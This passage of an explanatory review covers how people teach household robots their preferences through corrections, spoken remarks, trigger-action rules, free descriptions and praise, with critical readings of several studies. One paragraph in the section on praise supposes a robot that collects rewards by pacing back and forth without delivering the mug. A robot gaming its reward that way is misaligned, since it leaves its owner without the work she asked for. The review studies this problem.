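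Earlier systems made only one of these kinds of edit. The paper compared FLEX with one system that only adds features and another that starts with a long list and only removes them. In simulation, each system received five corrections, and the objects on the table changed between corrections. FLEX learned the intended preference after one or two corrections and kept it. The others got worse as the corrections accumulated, because they collected spurious features, didn't broaden features they had learned earlier, and fitted the latest scene too closely. When a robot has only a few demonstrations to learn from, each unnecessary feature adds another way to misinterpret them.

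The three separate steps also made the language model more reliable. When it rewrote the whole list at once, it scored 0.64 out of 1 in a simple case where one feature was missing, but 0.99 in a case that also required removing a feature. With the separate steps, FLEX scored at least 0.91 in all seven cases.

Twelve people from a university pool, five of whom had little or no experience with robots, then tried FLEX and the two older systems, giving each system five corrections. The tasks were to carry coffee past electronics, a lit candle past tissues and paper towels, and a bowling ball past a wineglass and a plate. Participants didn't choose the preferences themselves. The screen showed the robot's current path next to the one it was supposed to take, and they typed corrections. The arm was simulated because the older systems sometimes made a real one move erratically. Participants rated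 FLEX significantly higher than both alternatives for understanding their intent, but not for ease of use.

The researchers later combined these typed corrections with demonstrations that experts had recorded on a real arm, and FLEX again learned the intended preferences. This shows that the system can handle the way ordinary people phrase corrections, but not whether those people could also provide good enough demonstrations.

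FLEX depends on the language model's common sense, which, according to the paper, fails for personal or counterintuitive preferences. Suppose an owner wants coffee kept away from her laptop because her unfinished thesis is on it, but doesn't care about her old radio. If the robot broadens "laptop" to "electronics", it will also detour around the radio, and she will have to correct it again.

### How much slower is "slower"?

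FLEX also ignores corrections of degree. If the robot already has a feature for the laptop and its owner says "stay even further away", the remark doesn't change the feature's weight. Yet people naturally give corrections like "slower" or "further from me".

Yang, Jun and colleagues (2024), in *Trajectory Improvement and Reward Learning from Comparative Language Feedback*, designed a robot that can learn from such remarks. They trained a model on pairs of movements, each with a sentence describing the difference, such as "Move closer to the cube". The model learned to represent every movement as a point and every remark as an arrow from one point towards another. When a user says "move farther from the stove", the robot adds that arrow to the point for the movement she has just seen, and assumes she would prefer the result. It also assumes she mentioned the most important problem, so if she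 talks about the stove and not the speed, moving away from the stove probably matters more to her.

The user watches one movement before each remark, whereas a comparison requires watching two. In a study with a real robot, learning from remarks received ratings 23.9% higher on average than learning from comparisons, and took 11.3% less time.

But the training pushes all the arrows towards the same length, so the robot learns the direction of a change better than its size. Suppose the arm passes 20 cm from its owner and she would like 45 cm. If each remark moves it 20 cm, saying "further" twice takes it to 40 cm and then 60 cm. "Closer" brings it back to 40 cm, and it can keep switching between the two. A robot that remembered that 40 cm was too close and 60 cm too far could try 50 cm and then 45 cm, reaching the right distance after four remarks in total. Yang and colleagues think something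 similar limited their simulated robots when the robots handled each remark separately, because they could get stuck in a loop between movements that were good but not the best. Their method for learning rewards does use all the remarks together.

"Slower" also doesn't specify which part of the trip to slow down. The owner may mean the whole trip or only the last few centimetres before the mug reaches her hand. A push at least shows the robot where she wanted a change.

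### When people step in

The large pretrained policies in newer robots may have no list of features or weights for a correction to adjust, but people can still nudge these robots. In *Steering Autoregressive Vision-Language-Action Policies via Action Token Intervention*, Chan and Kao (2026) used a policy that generates each short stretch of movement as a series of codes, with the overall direction first and the fine details later. When a user presses one of six direction keys, the system replaces the first few codes, and the policy fills in the rest.

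Seven people tried this on two tasks, with up to three practice runs for each. The robot's success rate at putting a toy banana in a drawer and closing it rose from 10.0% alone to 72.5% with help. When it had to swap two sponges, it completed 16.7% of the steps alone and 93.8% with help. Users didn't have to control every detail, since the policy still closed the drawer gently when they pressed "forward". But the corrections don't change the policy, so an owner who steers her mug around the laptop will have to do it again the next time.

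People also have to notice in time that something is wrong, because a late correction leaves the robot with less to learn from. *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing* (Wang, Wang and Fitzgerald, 2026) analysed 3,585 corrections by 120 people from a university community, who watched a robot arm put blocks into holes. The participants believed the robot was learning from them, but it was following fixed plans, some of which aimed at the wrong place. Many people waited until the end of the movement to step in, and early corrections made up only 6.5% of the data.

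But novices don't always wait. *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (2026) found that novices supervising a remote robot stepped in earlier than more experienced people. They relied on clear signs of trouble, such as the robot stalling, getting close to an obstacle or returning to a place it had already visited. The two results are compatible because a robot stuck near a wall is obviously in trouble, while a block heading for slightly the wrong spot can look fine until the last moment.

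Preferences are often more like the block. An arm carrying coffee over a keyboard doesn't stall or hit anything, so an owner watching for signs of trouble may not react until the mug is above the keys. Her opinion of the robot may also affect how often she steps in. Wang and colleagues cite their own earlier finding that people intervene sooner, and sometimes unnecessarily, when a robot seems more competent.

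Stepping in doesn't guarantee an improvement either. *Q-OIL* (2026) studied eight people who already knew how to control robots remotely, using about 2,000 simulated attempts at three tasks. They too tended to intervene when the robot stalled. Measured against a fully trained policy, their action was better than the robot's in only 51.8% to 69.9% of corrections. The paper therefore recommends treating corrections as soft guidance rather than examples to copy exactly. This way of scoring could be misleading for preferences, though, because an owner who steers the mug around her laptop makes the trip less efficient on purpose.

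### Whether a fix carries over

Developers can make corrections last by retraining the policy on recordings of them. In *AutoIntervene* (2026), two rounds of this retraining improved performance across seven tasks more than adding complete demonstrations did. The recordings helped because they began where the robot had gone wrong and showed it how to recover.

The best results came when a program decided when to return control to the robot, which raised average success by 49.1 percentage points. People who decide this themselves may press the button too late, so the recording includes movements the robot could already do. An owner correcting her robot at home could easily do the same, especially if she is nervous about returning control.

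Those gains were in skills such as taking a peg out of its hole. A preference is harder to carry over to new situations because the robot has to infer what the correction was for. A policy retrained on corrections, like one trained on demonstrations, may repeat an owner's detour around her laptop even after the laptop has moved. A learned weight avoids this only if it applies to the feature she cared about. Bajcsy and colleagues tested learning only within the current task, and they say that how and when to apply what the robot learned to new tasks is an open question.

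FLEX comes closest to an answer, because the preferences it learned still applied when the objects on the table changed. Participants had taught it to protect a laptop, and it also protected a phone, as the researchers intended. In a real home, the robot would be guessing that the owner wanted both protected, and that guess might not be tested until the robot carried coffee past the phone.

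## What can people convey by saying or programming what they want?

An owner can say a rule like "Never carry drinks over electronics" in about three seconds, and the robot then doesn't have to infer whether to protect her phone as well as her laptop.

People leave out exceptions that seem obvious to them. Suppose a user tells her robot to clear away any cup that has stood on the table for an hour. She probably won't add "unless somebody is still drinking from it", but if she cleared the table herself as a demonstration, she would leave a half-full cup alone without thinking about it. Some habits are also hard to put into words. Many people can see at a glance that a towel is folded wrong but would struggle to describe how they fold one.

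Much of the evidence on how well people write rules comes from smart homes, where owners have long been able to program lights and heating with very simple rules.

### If this, then that

In trigger-action programming, a user chooses a trigger and an action, and the system carries out the action whenever the trigger occurs. An example is "If the doorbell rings, then turn on the hall light." An owner who schedules her NEO to tidy up at six is using a simple rule of this kind, with the time as the trigger.

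Huang and Cakmak (2015), in *Supporting Mental Model Accuracy in Trigger-Action Programming*, point out that trigger-action programming blurs some important differences. A trigger can be a momentary event, such as the doorbell ringing, or a state that lasts for a while, such as rain. Actions also differ in how they end. Brewing coffee ends by itself, but a light stays on until something turns it off.

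In one study, 60 people online, about half of whom had never programmed, were asked what various rules would do. For "If it is between 3:00 and 4:00 pm", 46 thought the action could start at any time during that hour. For "If it is raining", only 6 thought it could start at any time during the rain, and everyone else expected it within ten minutes. So an owner who writes "If it is between 3:00 and 4:00 pm, vacuum the bedroom" may expect the robot to start at exactly 3:00 or be happy with 3:30, and the robot can't tell which from the rule.

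People also disagreed about how actions end. When an event such as the doorbell turned the lights on, 56% thought the lights would stay on, compared with 33% when the trigger was a state such as rain. Many expected the lights to go off when the rain stopped. On IFTTT ("if this, then that"), a service with millions of users, the lights would stay on until another rule turned them off.

In a second study, 42 people wrote rules themselves. One task was to keep the heating off unless the temperature outside fell below 40°F. Thirty-three participants wrote a rule to turn the heating on but no rule to turn it off again, and only 6 wrote both. Another task was to send an email on days when the participant got to work by nine. Half the participants wrote "If I arrive at work and it turns 9:00 am", which works only if they arrive at exactly nine.

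Eight people asked to set up an alert for intruders during working hours left out the hours, so their rule would have sent an email whenever they walked through their living room. Huang and Cakmak suspect that some of them were thinking of an ordinary burglar alarm, which people switch off when they come home. Even after writing all these rules, 15 of the 42 participants expected a thermostat that came on because of snow to turn off automatically when the snow stopped.

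### Repairing a household rule

Suppose an owner's robot has a quiet mode, in which it doesn't vacuum. One rule turns quiet mode on at 9 pm, when her children go to bed, and another turns it off at 7 am. She adds "If I am on a call, turn quiet mode on." Her first call ends at 10:30 am, but no rule turns quiet mode off when a call ends, so the robot doesn't vacuum for the rest of the day.

The obvious fix, adding "When a call ends, turn quiet mode off," makes sense by itself but can cancel the bedtime rule. If she takes a call at 8:45 pm and hangs up at 9:15, the robot leaves quiet mode and may start vacuuming outside the children's bedroom.

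A better fix is to replace all four rules with one that describes when quiet mode should be on: "Use quiet mode as long as I am on a call or it is between 9 pm and 7 am. Otherwise, use normal mode."

| Time | What happens | Call rule only | With "when a call ends" | With "as long as" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10:00 am | Call starts | Quiet | Quiet | Quiet |
| 10:30 am | Call ends | **Quiet** | Normal | Normal |
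| 8:45 pm | Call starts | Quiet | Quiet | Quiet |
| 9:00 pm | Bedtime | Quiet | Quiet | Quiet |
| 9:15 pm | Call ends | Quiet | **Normal** | Quiet |

The entries in bold are mistakes. Huang and Cakmak recommend offering users wording like "as long as" and "otherwise". They also suggest that the system warn users when an action won't undo itself and offer to write the missing rule. In this example, accepting that offer would have fixed the morning problem but caused the one at night, so the system would also need to check each new rule against the old ones.

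### How often rules go wrong

*How Users Interpret Bugs in Trigger-Action Programming* (2019) identifies ten classes of error, involving control flow, timing and mistaken expectations. In an online study, 153 people read rules written by the researchers, half of which contained an error, and predicted what would happen. For most of the ten classes, people found it harder to predict the behaviour of rules with errors. Owners who hope to catch mistakes by reading through their rules are therefore more likely to misread the faulty ones.

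Some rules are much harder to write than others. In *Towards Usable Security Analysis Tools for Trigger-Action Programming*, McCall, Zeng and colleagues (2023) asked 447 people to write policies for a smart home. Over 90% wrote an appropriate policy in some scenarios, and nobody did in others. Experience with a real system doesn't seem to prevent mistakes. Nandi and Ernst checked 96 rules that users had written for openHAB, an open-source home automation platform, and found that 80% had too few triggers to work correctly.

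Better tools can prevent some of these errors. With AutoTap, users describe what they want to be true, for example that the heating is never on while a window is open, and the program writes the rules. Novices made significantly fewer mistakes this way than when they wrote the rules themselves. Zancanaro et al. (2022) found some evidence that people got better at spotting faulty rules after reading an explanation of how the system evaluates them. Using "when" for events and "while" for states also seemed to help, although "when" is a little ambiguous because people also use it for states, as in "when it's raining".

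Home Assistant, another home automation platform, has been testing triggers that describe everyday purposes instead of technical signals. According to frenck.dev's *More power, less complexity*, users can then start with what they want their home to react to. That should make the right trigger easier to find, but users would still have to remember to turn the heating off.

A robot can also show people what their rules would make it do. PRogramAR is an augmented reality system that simulates the robot's behaviour in the actual room and checks immediately whether the robot can carry out a rule. Seventeen people aged 18 to 83 used it to program a robot to help with three tasks. A simulation like this would probably reveal that a robot takes the wrong cup, but it would reveal the quiet-mode conflict only if the owner thought to simulate an evening call.

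### Programming and the sense of control

Owners may want to program a robot even if it would do the job well without them. Yang, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *Preserving Sense of Agency*, asked 21 people aged 18 to 34 to imagine using four versions of the same household robot. One version decided for itself how to do chores, one learned from the user, a professional operated the third remotely, and the user operated the fourth. For each version, they answered six questions on a 1-to-5 scale about topics such as control, predictability and responsibility.

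The researchers' statistical model predicted that people would rate their sense of control at 3.4 for the robot they operated themselves, 2.5 for the one they had taught, and 1.5 for the fully autonomous one. The robot operated by a remote professional rated about as low as the autonomous one, which is a concern for companies like Tau that rely on operators. But the predicted rating rose to 2.6 if the user trusted the operator.

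People's choice of robot also depended on how risky the task was. For watering plants and fetching the mail, they mostly preferred the autonomous robot or the one they had taught. For preparing a snack for a child with allergies or fetching medication, they overwhelmingly wanted to operate the robot themselves and ranked the autonomous one last.

Yang and colleagues conclude that programming a robot preserves people's sense of control, but the evidence is limited. A rating of 2.5 is below the middle of the scale, and none of the participants used the robots they rated. The survey also described the "programmed" robot as one that learns by watching demonstrations and lets the user take over with a controller. People may have valued the controller more than the teaching, and the results don't show how they would feel about a robot that followed rules they had written.

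More detailed controls can also change how people see a robot. In a University of Chicago experiment presented in 2025, Alex Wuqi Zhang set up a conference room as a living space, where participants handed a robot butler their bags, chatted with it about their day and asked it for snacks. Some could program each behaviour in detail, some had only simple sliders and buttons, and others had no controls. People with the detailed controls saw the robot less as an independent social being and more as a preprogrammed tool.

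In *Customizing Robot Personality* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026), 79 people planned a social event with a robot, and 39 of them could adjust its personality with five sliders, for example from "Quiet & Reserved" to "Talkative & Enthusiastic". Those 39 saw the robot as less of a social agent, especially if it was humanoid, but they also reported better rapport with it, mainly if it wasn't humanoid. After the first planning session, 28 of them changed the settings, which suggests that people partly discover what they want by trying a setting out.

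Both experiments used robots that hold conversations. An owner may not care whether a laundry-folding robot seems like a social being, and she might even prefer a tool. For a robot that also keeps someone company, a few sliders are probably a better starting point than a long list of detailed options.

### Describing a preference freely

Language models let people program a robot without menus or sliders. *SkillComposer* (2026), for example, had people with little or no programming experience use plain language to program a robot to rearrange objects on a table, prepare a meal and feed someone. People can describe preferences the same way, which could help those who find other kinds of teaching exhausting.

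Shankar, Ding and Gao (2026), in *Low-Burden LLM-Based Preference Learning*, studied ten adults with partial or complete paralysis, whose average age was 45. The participants watched videos of a robot bringing them things in a kitchen. Each then used three methods, in varying order, to convey how fast the robot should move, how often it should notify them and how much distance it should keep.

| Method | What people provided | Average time |
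|---|---|---|
| Questionnaire | Chosen settings for seven situations | 4 min 10 s |
| Free description | 73 words on average, by speech or text | 6 min 16 s |
| Comparisons | About 41 answers out of a planned 153 | Stopped at 30 min |

Participants found free description less demanding than comparisons on every measure of workload. But they had to compare every possible pair of options, while the robots in earlier studies learned an assigned preference from six to ten well-chosen questions. Each comparison also took about 44 seconds, compared with seven seconds for the clips of the walking robot. So the study shows that describing a preference is easier than answering an exhaustive list of comparisons, and a short list might have done much better.

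The questionnaire compared better with free description. It took two minutes less, but people found it more demanding mentally and physically. Average effort and frustration were slightly higher for free description, which Shankar and colleagues attribute to one participant who had just finished the comparisons and was already exhausted.

To turn a description into behaviour, a language model first identifies the need behind each remark, using a framework from occupational therapy. If a user says she feels unsafe with the robot on her left, the model might infer that the robot should normally keep a medium distance but stay further away when approaching her side. The model writes down this preference with a reason and converts it into a series of yes-or-no questions that the robot can follow. The system repeats the process ten times, and a second language model picks the version with the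 fewest structural faults. In early tests, going directly from people's words to the robot's rules caused severe logical errors.

Two experts checked all 42 preferences that the model had inferred and found that it had converted every one correctly into rules. They checked only this last step. Whether the model had inferred people's preferences correctly in the first place is a matter of judgement. The participants and three occupational therapists mostly approved of the finished rules, but nobody saw a robot follow them. The researchers tested only people who could speak or type, so the method may not suit someone whose paralysis makes both difficult.

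Free description does let people say how one preference depends on another, an advantage that the times don't measure. Shankar and colleagues give the example of a user who prefers a fast robot to a slow one and a silent robot to a talkative one, but hates a robot that is both fast and silent because it startles her. A robot that gives each feature a weight and adds up the weights would choose that combination. The user can prevent this by saying, "If you're coming quickly, let me hear you."

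### When the robot asks

To describe a preference, people have to realise that the robot needs to know it. One participant in the study by Shankar and colleagues gave only four words of feedback. Hu, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *EgoAsk*, built a system that asks people about their belongings while they use them. The user wears smart glasses, so the robot can see what she is handling. If she drinks from a cup, it might ask, "What do you usually drink from this cup?"

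To choose a question, a language model lists chores the robot might do with the cup and the personal information that would affect how it does them, such as who owns the cup or where it belongs. It removes whatever the robot already knows. It then gives each remaining item two scores from 0 to 2, one for relevance to what the user is doing and one for usefulness in later chores, and multiplies them. The robot asks about the item with the highest product, or stays silent if every product is zero.

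Eighteen people aged 19 to 33 tidied three sets of five objects in a room arranged as a home. With one set they decided what to tell the robot, with another the robot asked questions afterwards, and with the third it asked while they were tidying. It could ask up to three questions per object. The burden scores in the table are average ratings from 1 to 7, and lower is better.

| | User decides what to say | Questions afterwards | Questions during the task |
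|---|---|---|---|
| Working out what the robot still needs to know | 4.67 | 2.87 | 2.72 |
| Having to recall the situation | 3.94 | 5.33 | 3.56 |
| Interruption | 2.52 | 2.28 | 3.20 |
| Overall workload | 3.13 | 3.01 | 3.09 |
| People who ranked it first | 2 | 5 | 11 |

Questions helped people work out what to say. One participant said they "basically wouldn't say" how they used an object or where it usually went unless asked. Asking during the task also meant that people didn't have to remember what they had done with each object. It may have interrupted them more, though the evidence for that is weak, and overall workload hardly differed between the three methods. Some people still preferred to finish tidying and then answer questions somewhere comfortable.

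The study didn't test accuracy, because the robot never had to use what people taught it. The researchers also provided the objects and asked participants to treat them as their own, so it's hard to know how people would answer about a mug they have owned for ten years. They might answer more easily or have more exceptions to explain.

Several people wanted to check what the robot had learned. When it told one participant "Okay, I've remembered it", the participant wondered what it had remembered. A robot could repeat the preference back before acting on it, but users may differ in how much of this they want. *Aligning Task Goals before Execution* (Jia, Ye and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 113 adolescents, younger adults, older adults and wheelchair users about how they would like to agree on a goal with a robot before it starts a task. All four groups prioritised efficient ways to give instructions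 and reliable feedback from the robot. Adolescents emphasised efficiency, while wheelchair users valued transparency, and the researchers think older adults may benefit from more explanation of unfamiliar technology. These are expectations about future robots, and people may want fewer confirmations once they have heard the same one many times.

### Words, settings or examples?

Words work best for prohibitions, exceptions and anything that depends on circumstances the robot may not see during a lesson. An owner can say "not when my grandchildren are here" in a few seconds, but she would have to wait for them to visit to demonstrate it. She can also give a reason, which helps the robot decide what to do about an object she never mentioned.

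Settings work well when there are few options and the manufacturer can foresee them. The questionnaire was the quickest method in the paralysis study. A slider avoids the ambiguity of a word like "slower", because the owner can see how far she has moved it. But someone has to design a new setting for each new ability, and few owners will look through 200 settings to find the one for towels.

Examples are better for the towels themselves, and for other preferences that people can show or recognise more easily than explain, but they convey strict limits poorly. An owner who wants the robot never to enter the bathroom while somebody is in it should say so, because a robot that has only seen her wait outside a few times may infer that she was in no hurry rather than following a rule.

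A robot can also use examples to suggest a rule. Trace2TAP does this for smart offices. It analyses a log of how people use their lights and other devices, and writes trigger-action rules that would do the same. People choose the rules they like, and if they keep undoing an automatic action, the system proposes a modified rule. In a trial in seven offices, people often chose the rules that the system had ranked highly. A household robot could do the same with the cups on the table. If its owner has twice taken back a half-full cup, it could suggest adding "unless there is still something in it" to the rule, and she would only have to say yes.

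## What do people think the robot has learned?

A robot's owner usually has to guess what it has learned from her behaviour. She finds out what it has inferred when it suggests a change to a rule, such as adding "unless there is still something in it" to a rule about cups. Her beliefs about how the robot learns and what it has learned so far, which researchers call her mental model, affect what she teaches it next and when she stops. If she believes it already keeps drinks away from all her electronics, she won't bother to teach it about her phone.

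Sena and Howard (2019), in *Quantifying Teaching Behaviour in Robot Learning from Demonstration*, included the teacher's belief about what the robot has learned in a formal model of robot teaching. In their model, the teacher can't see what the robot has learned, so she estimates it from the few attempts she has watched and her existing assumptions about robots. She then chooses her next demonstration to fill the gaps she believes are left. If she overestimates the robot, she stops too early, and it fails in situations she never showed it. Underestimating it leads her to waste time on demonstrations that add almost nothing.

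### Common mistakes

People often expect a robot to learn what they meant to teach. Richter, Wersing and Vollmer (2025), in *Improving Human-Robot Teaching by Quantifying and Reducing Mental Model Mismatch*, give the example of someone who wanted to teach a virtual robot about large game pieces but showed it three small ones. The robot learned "small", whereas a human pupil might have asked whether there was a mistake.

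People also want to explain things to robots that can't use explanations. *Teaching is a Process* (Hilpert, Baraka and Broekens, 2026) asked people how they would help two robots that were learning by trial and error. One participant wanted to "let the robot know where the dirt's and vase are", although the robot's learning method couldn't take in such a fact. The question was hypothetical, so the participant may have wished the robot could use the information without believing that it could. It is easier to believe this of a robot that talks, because it could reply sensibly to "My thesis is on that laptop" even if the remark had no effect on the software that moves its arm.

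People may expect a robot to generalise from what they teach it, as a child who has seen someone toast bread will probably try a bagel next. In *Train your robot in AR* (2025), 33 people at a research institute taught a virtual robot to use kitchen appliances and could then ask it to do things such as heat a slice of pizza. In 19 of their 84 requests, they asked for something they had neither demonstrated nor covered in their answers to the robot's questions. The robot had generalised enough to find a plan for only 6 of the 19. Some of these people may have been testing the robot's limits, but more than half of all 84 requests failed because it hadn't generalised enough.

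There is less evidence on what people believe robots remember. A robot can seem to have ignored or forgotten a lesson when it hasn't had a chance to use it. In *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers* (Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal, 2006), 18 people trained a simulated kitchen robot called Sophie. Its progress often became visible only after it had failed and started again. Robots can also retain lessons that people believe they have replaced. Sena and Howard's robots learned from every demonstration in a session, so a good demonstration didn't erase an earlier clumsy one.

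The robot's appearance may encourage some of these assumptions. *Indicating Robot Vision Capabilities with Augmented Reality* (2025) says people can misjudge a robot's abilities because it looks somewhat human. The owner of a humanoid may assume, for instance, that it can see whatever she would see from the same spot. An online study in *Why robots should be technical* (Hindemith, Vollmer and colleagues, 2020) found that explaining the technical concepts behind a robot improved people's mental models.

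### Praise as a message

In reinforcement learning, a program tries out actions and learns to choose those that earn the highest total score. If a person's praise provides the score, the program may learn to collect praise without doing the job. Suppose an owner says "good" whenever her robot carries a mug a step closer to her desk, and says nothing when it steps back. If each "good" is worth one point, a robot that starts four steps away earns four points by delivering the mug, and then the praise stops. If it walks back and forth instead, it earns another point every two steps for as long as she keeps praising it.

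*People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements* (Ho, Cushman and colleagues, 2019) tested whether people avoid giving feedback that lets a learner collect rewards by going in circles. Thirty-nine people online trained virtual dogs to follow a path to a house without stepping into the garden. They watched 24 single steps, each by a different dog, and responded on a scale from a mild electric shock to a few treats. Thirty-six of them gave feedback that a dog interested only in rewards could have exploited in this way. For one six-step loop through the garden and back, the feedback added up to an average of +1.2, where the biggest reward counted as 1.

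The participants also judged which mixtures of reward and punishment a dog would find worthwhile, so the loops didn't depend on values the researchers had chosen. Another 80 people produced loops about as often, whether their scale offered only physical rewards and punishments or only praise and scolding. In later experiments, people taught a dog that improved over time and programs that responded to their feedback, and they still tended to use praise to mean "that was right" rather than as a reward. *Using Machine Teaching to Investigate Human Assumptions when Teaching Reinforcement Learners* (2020) notes that people can teach each other simple concepts almost optimally, but failed to teach simple reinforcement learners to stay on a trail in a 3×3 grid.

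Praise can be ambiguous even when it is meant as a message. Of Ho and colleagues' first 39 participants, 15 mostly rewarded steps in the right direction, while 16 rewarded any step that stayed on the path, including steps backwards. An owner who says "good" as her mug goes past the laptop could mean that the robot has found the best route, or only that the mug isn't above the keyboard. The robot can avoid the loops by treating praise as evidence of what she wants, as it can with a push or a comparison, but it still has to work out which meaning she intended.

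People also give praise for actions the robot hasn't taken yet. Thomaz and colleagues told participants that they could give Sophie only feedback, and that they could attach it to a particular object. Fifteen of the 18 gave positive feedback about an empty bowl or tray on the shelf, presumably to get Sophie to use it. The program treated this as a reward for Sophie's last action. About 70% of feedback was positive, and most participants gave more praise than criticism even early on, when Sophie was still making many mistakes.

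But the participants' mental models improved as they taught. Many stopped attaching feedback to objects once they noticed it made no difference, and they gave more feedback overall when they saw it was helping. All but one taught Sophie to bake a cake. However, they could start again after every failure, while an owner might wait days to see whether her robot has learned anything from a lesson about guests.

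### Deciding what to teach next

Hilpert and colleagues studied how people choose what to teach a robot next. Thirty-four people watched videos of a cleaning robot and of a robot arm that pushed medication towards a patient, each at an early, middle and late stage of training. After each video they wrote how they would help, giving 204 answers in total. Nobody taught a robot live, because people who do so soon adapt to its quirks, and the researchers wanted their first instincts.

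The TOSS framework, developed from participants' answers, divides a teaching decision into a trigger, an objective, a signal and a strategy. For example, one participant would have encouraged "shorter, more precise movements" because the arm sometimes moved "dramatically horizontally". This movement was the trigger, precision was the objective, advice was the signal, and the strategy was to coach the robot as it worked.

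Participants judged the robots against their earlier performance as well as by how well they did the task. One wrote that the cleaning robot had "really improved its pathway", which isn't the same as saying that it was good. An owner might therefore praise a wide route around her laptop in the first week, when the robot has just stopped flying over the keyboard, and complain a month later that the same route is slow. If the robot treats both reactions as evidence about fixed preference weights, the reactions will partly cancel out, even though her preference hasn't changed.

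People sometimes chose to give no feedback, either because the robot had mastered the task or because they wanted it to learn on its own. Others didn't want to coach it at all. Some of them proposed adding sensors or rewriting its software, and some would have changed the task, like the participant who "wouldnt have that many vases". At home, an owner may find it easier to move her laptop than to teach the robot to go around it. The robot then doesn't learn to avoid the laptop, and the same problem occurs the next time she leaves it in the way.

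These answers show the range of things people might try, but not how often they would try each one with a robot in front of them. The question also allowed for ideas that few owners could carry out, such as giving the robot a new gripper.

### Feedback on what the teacher meant

Richter and colleagues tested whether people teach better when they find out if the robot learned what they intended. They recruited 150 people aged 18 to 70 online to teach a virtual robot a puzzle. The robot had to fill a 3×3 grid with pieces so that no colour, shape or size appeared twice in any row or column. In each of up to 25 lessons, the participant laid out three pieces and described the lesson's purpose in at most ten words. The robot learned only from the pieces, not the description. Three blue pieces taught it "blue", and three pieces of different colours taught it that colours should differ. After every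 fifth lesson, the robot filled in the grid using what it had learned so far.

A separate program, which the researchers called the supervisor, gave feedback to two of the three groups of 50. One group heard only whether the robot had learned anything from the last lesson. The other got feedback based on a mismatch score. A language model picked out the concepts in the participant's description, and the supervisor compared them with what the robot had learned:

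mismatch = 1 − (concepts both intended and learned / all concepts learned)

If the robot learned nothing, the score was 1. In the example with the large pieces, the participant intended "large" but the robot learned "small", so the score was 1 − 0/1 = 1, a complete mismatch.

Another of the paper's examples doesn't fit this formula. A participant who wanted to teach "different shapes and colors" laid out pieces with three colours but only two shapes, and the robot learned only that colours should differ. The paper gives this lesson a score of 0.5, but the formula gives 1 − 1/1 = 0, a perfect match. Getting 0.5 requires dividing by the two concepts the participant intended instead of the one the robot learned. It isn't clear which version the supervisor used, but with the printed formula it would have told this participant that the robot had learned the lesson correctly.

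The supervisor also averaged the scores over all the lessons so far. If someone's first 19 lessons averaged 0.8 and her twentieth scored a perfect 0, her average would fall only to 0.76, so she would have had trouble seeing what she had just done right. Participants rated their agreement with each statement in the table from 1 to 5.

| | Feedback on intention | Feedback on performance | No feedback |
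|---|---|---|---|
| Average score, out of 13 | 10.52 | 9.54 | 8.88 |
| Share of the maximum | 80.9% | 73.4% | 68.3% |
| "I have a correct mental model" of how the robot learns | 2.06 | 2.24 | 2.28 |
| "I got helpful feedback from the system" | 1.94 | 2.28 | 2.02 |
| "I was frustrated" | 4.56 | 4.28 | 4.48 |

Feedback on intention clearly worked better than no feedback (p = 0.003), but its advantage over feedback on performance is much less certain. That difference was about one concept and was barely significant in a one-sided test, which looks for a difference only in the direction the researchers predicted. A two-sided test would give a p-value of about 0.10. The researchers also compared three pairs of groups and don't report correcting for multiple comparisons.

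Richter and colleagues conclude that feedback on intention improved people's understanding, because the group that received it taught the robot more concepts as the lessons went on. But that group rated its own understanding at about 2 out of 5, no higher than the other groups did. The researchers suggest that the feedback may have helped because it didn't reward accidents. Someone who meant to teach "large" but taught "small" would have got positive feedback in the performance group, and might have carried on with the same wrong idea. People can understand more than they realise. The researchers could have checked this by asking participants what the robot would learn from a new set of pieces, but they relied on participants' own ratings.

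This kind of feedback may have little use at home. If a robot's software can interpret an owner's description of a lesson well enough to score it, the robot could often learn from the description directly.

### Letting the robot try

Sena and Howard let people watch how the robot handled situations they hadn't demonstrated. In their first experiment, 30 novices had to teach a small robot to reach the goal of a maze from anywhere in a starting zone by guiding its arm. The researchers tested 140 starting points and defined efficiency as the share of successful starts divided by the number of demonstrations. For example, a robot that succeeded from 126 of the 140 points after seven demonstrations would score 90%/7, or about 12.9%.

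Without feedback, the median efficiency was 7.6%. People tended to give too few demonstrations, and only seven got reasonably good results. When people saw a map after each demonstration, with the robot's successful paths in green and its failures in red, the median rose to 13.4%, and everyone's robot came close to covering the whole zone. Rules about where to demonstrate next raised the median only to 14%, which was not a significant improvement. Everyone tried all three versions, apparently in that order, so practice may explain part of the gain.

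Most chores have too many possible situations to draw on a map, so the second experiment used real attempts instead. Thirty-six people from a plant-growing business, in four groups of nine, taught a robot to remove plants from any of 100 positions in a tray. Each person had three sessions of up to 15 minutes. The efficiency figures in the table are averages, and the other columns are totals for each group.

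| What people saw while teaching | Efficiency | Positions the robot couldn't handle | Demonstrations that added little | Demonstrations with the wrong plant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing until the end of the session | 12.8% | 499 | 54 | 4 |
| The robot repeating each demonstration | 13.9% | 619 | 51 | 0 |
| Tests they chose themselves | 15.3% | 485 | 39 | 3 |
| Tests in the four corners and the centre | 23.5% | 827 | 6 | 3 |

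Sena and Howard report efficiency improvements of about 169% to 180% across the two experiments, but these figures are ratios. Guided teachers were about 1.7 to 1.8 times as efficient as the others, an increase of roughly 70% to 80%.

Measuring efficiency also favours people who give few demonstrations. Those who saw tests in the corners and centre wasted hardly any demonstrations, but their robots still failed at more positions than any other group's. Their five tests took about 25 seconds each, or over two minutes in total, which left time for only a few demonstrations in a session. Some people may also have stopped because they thought the robot was ready. An owner with a free afternoon may care less about efficiency than about whether the robot can do the job in the end.

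Watching the robot repeat a demonstration seems to have helped people notice when they had picked the wrong plant, but it didn't show them whether the robot could generalise. Letting them choose their own tests helped little, probably because they didn't know which positions would be informative. A household robot could choose some tests itself. After a lesson about a laptop, for example, it could show how it would carry a mug past a phone. The earlier soil and table study gives some support to this approach, since people who had both previews and advice predicted their robots' performance more accurately.

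Guidance can also improve people's teaching after it ends. In *Training Humans to Teach Robots*, Sun, Zhu and Howard (2026) worked out which demonstrations made robots succeed and used augmented reality to train people to give similar ones. In a study with 20 novices, the trained group then taught robots without guidance. On a block task, their robots' success rate was an average of 63 percentage points higher than that of robots taught by untrained people. Two months later, the trained group still had an advantage of 24 points on avoiding obstacles and 39 on handling unfamiliar fruit. This is a much clearer benefit than that of the earlier training curriculum, perhaps because the guidance was based on how robots actually performed. But people may have picked up better habits without getting better at predicting what a robot can do.

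### Gaze, graphics and summaries

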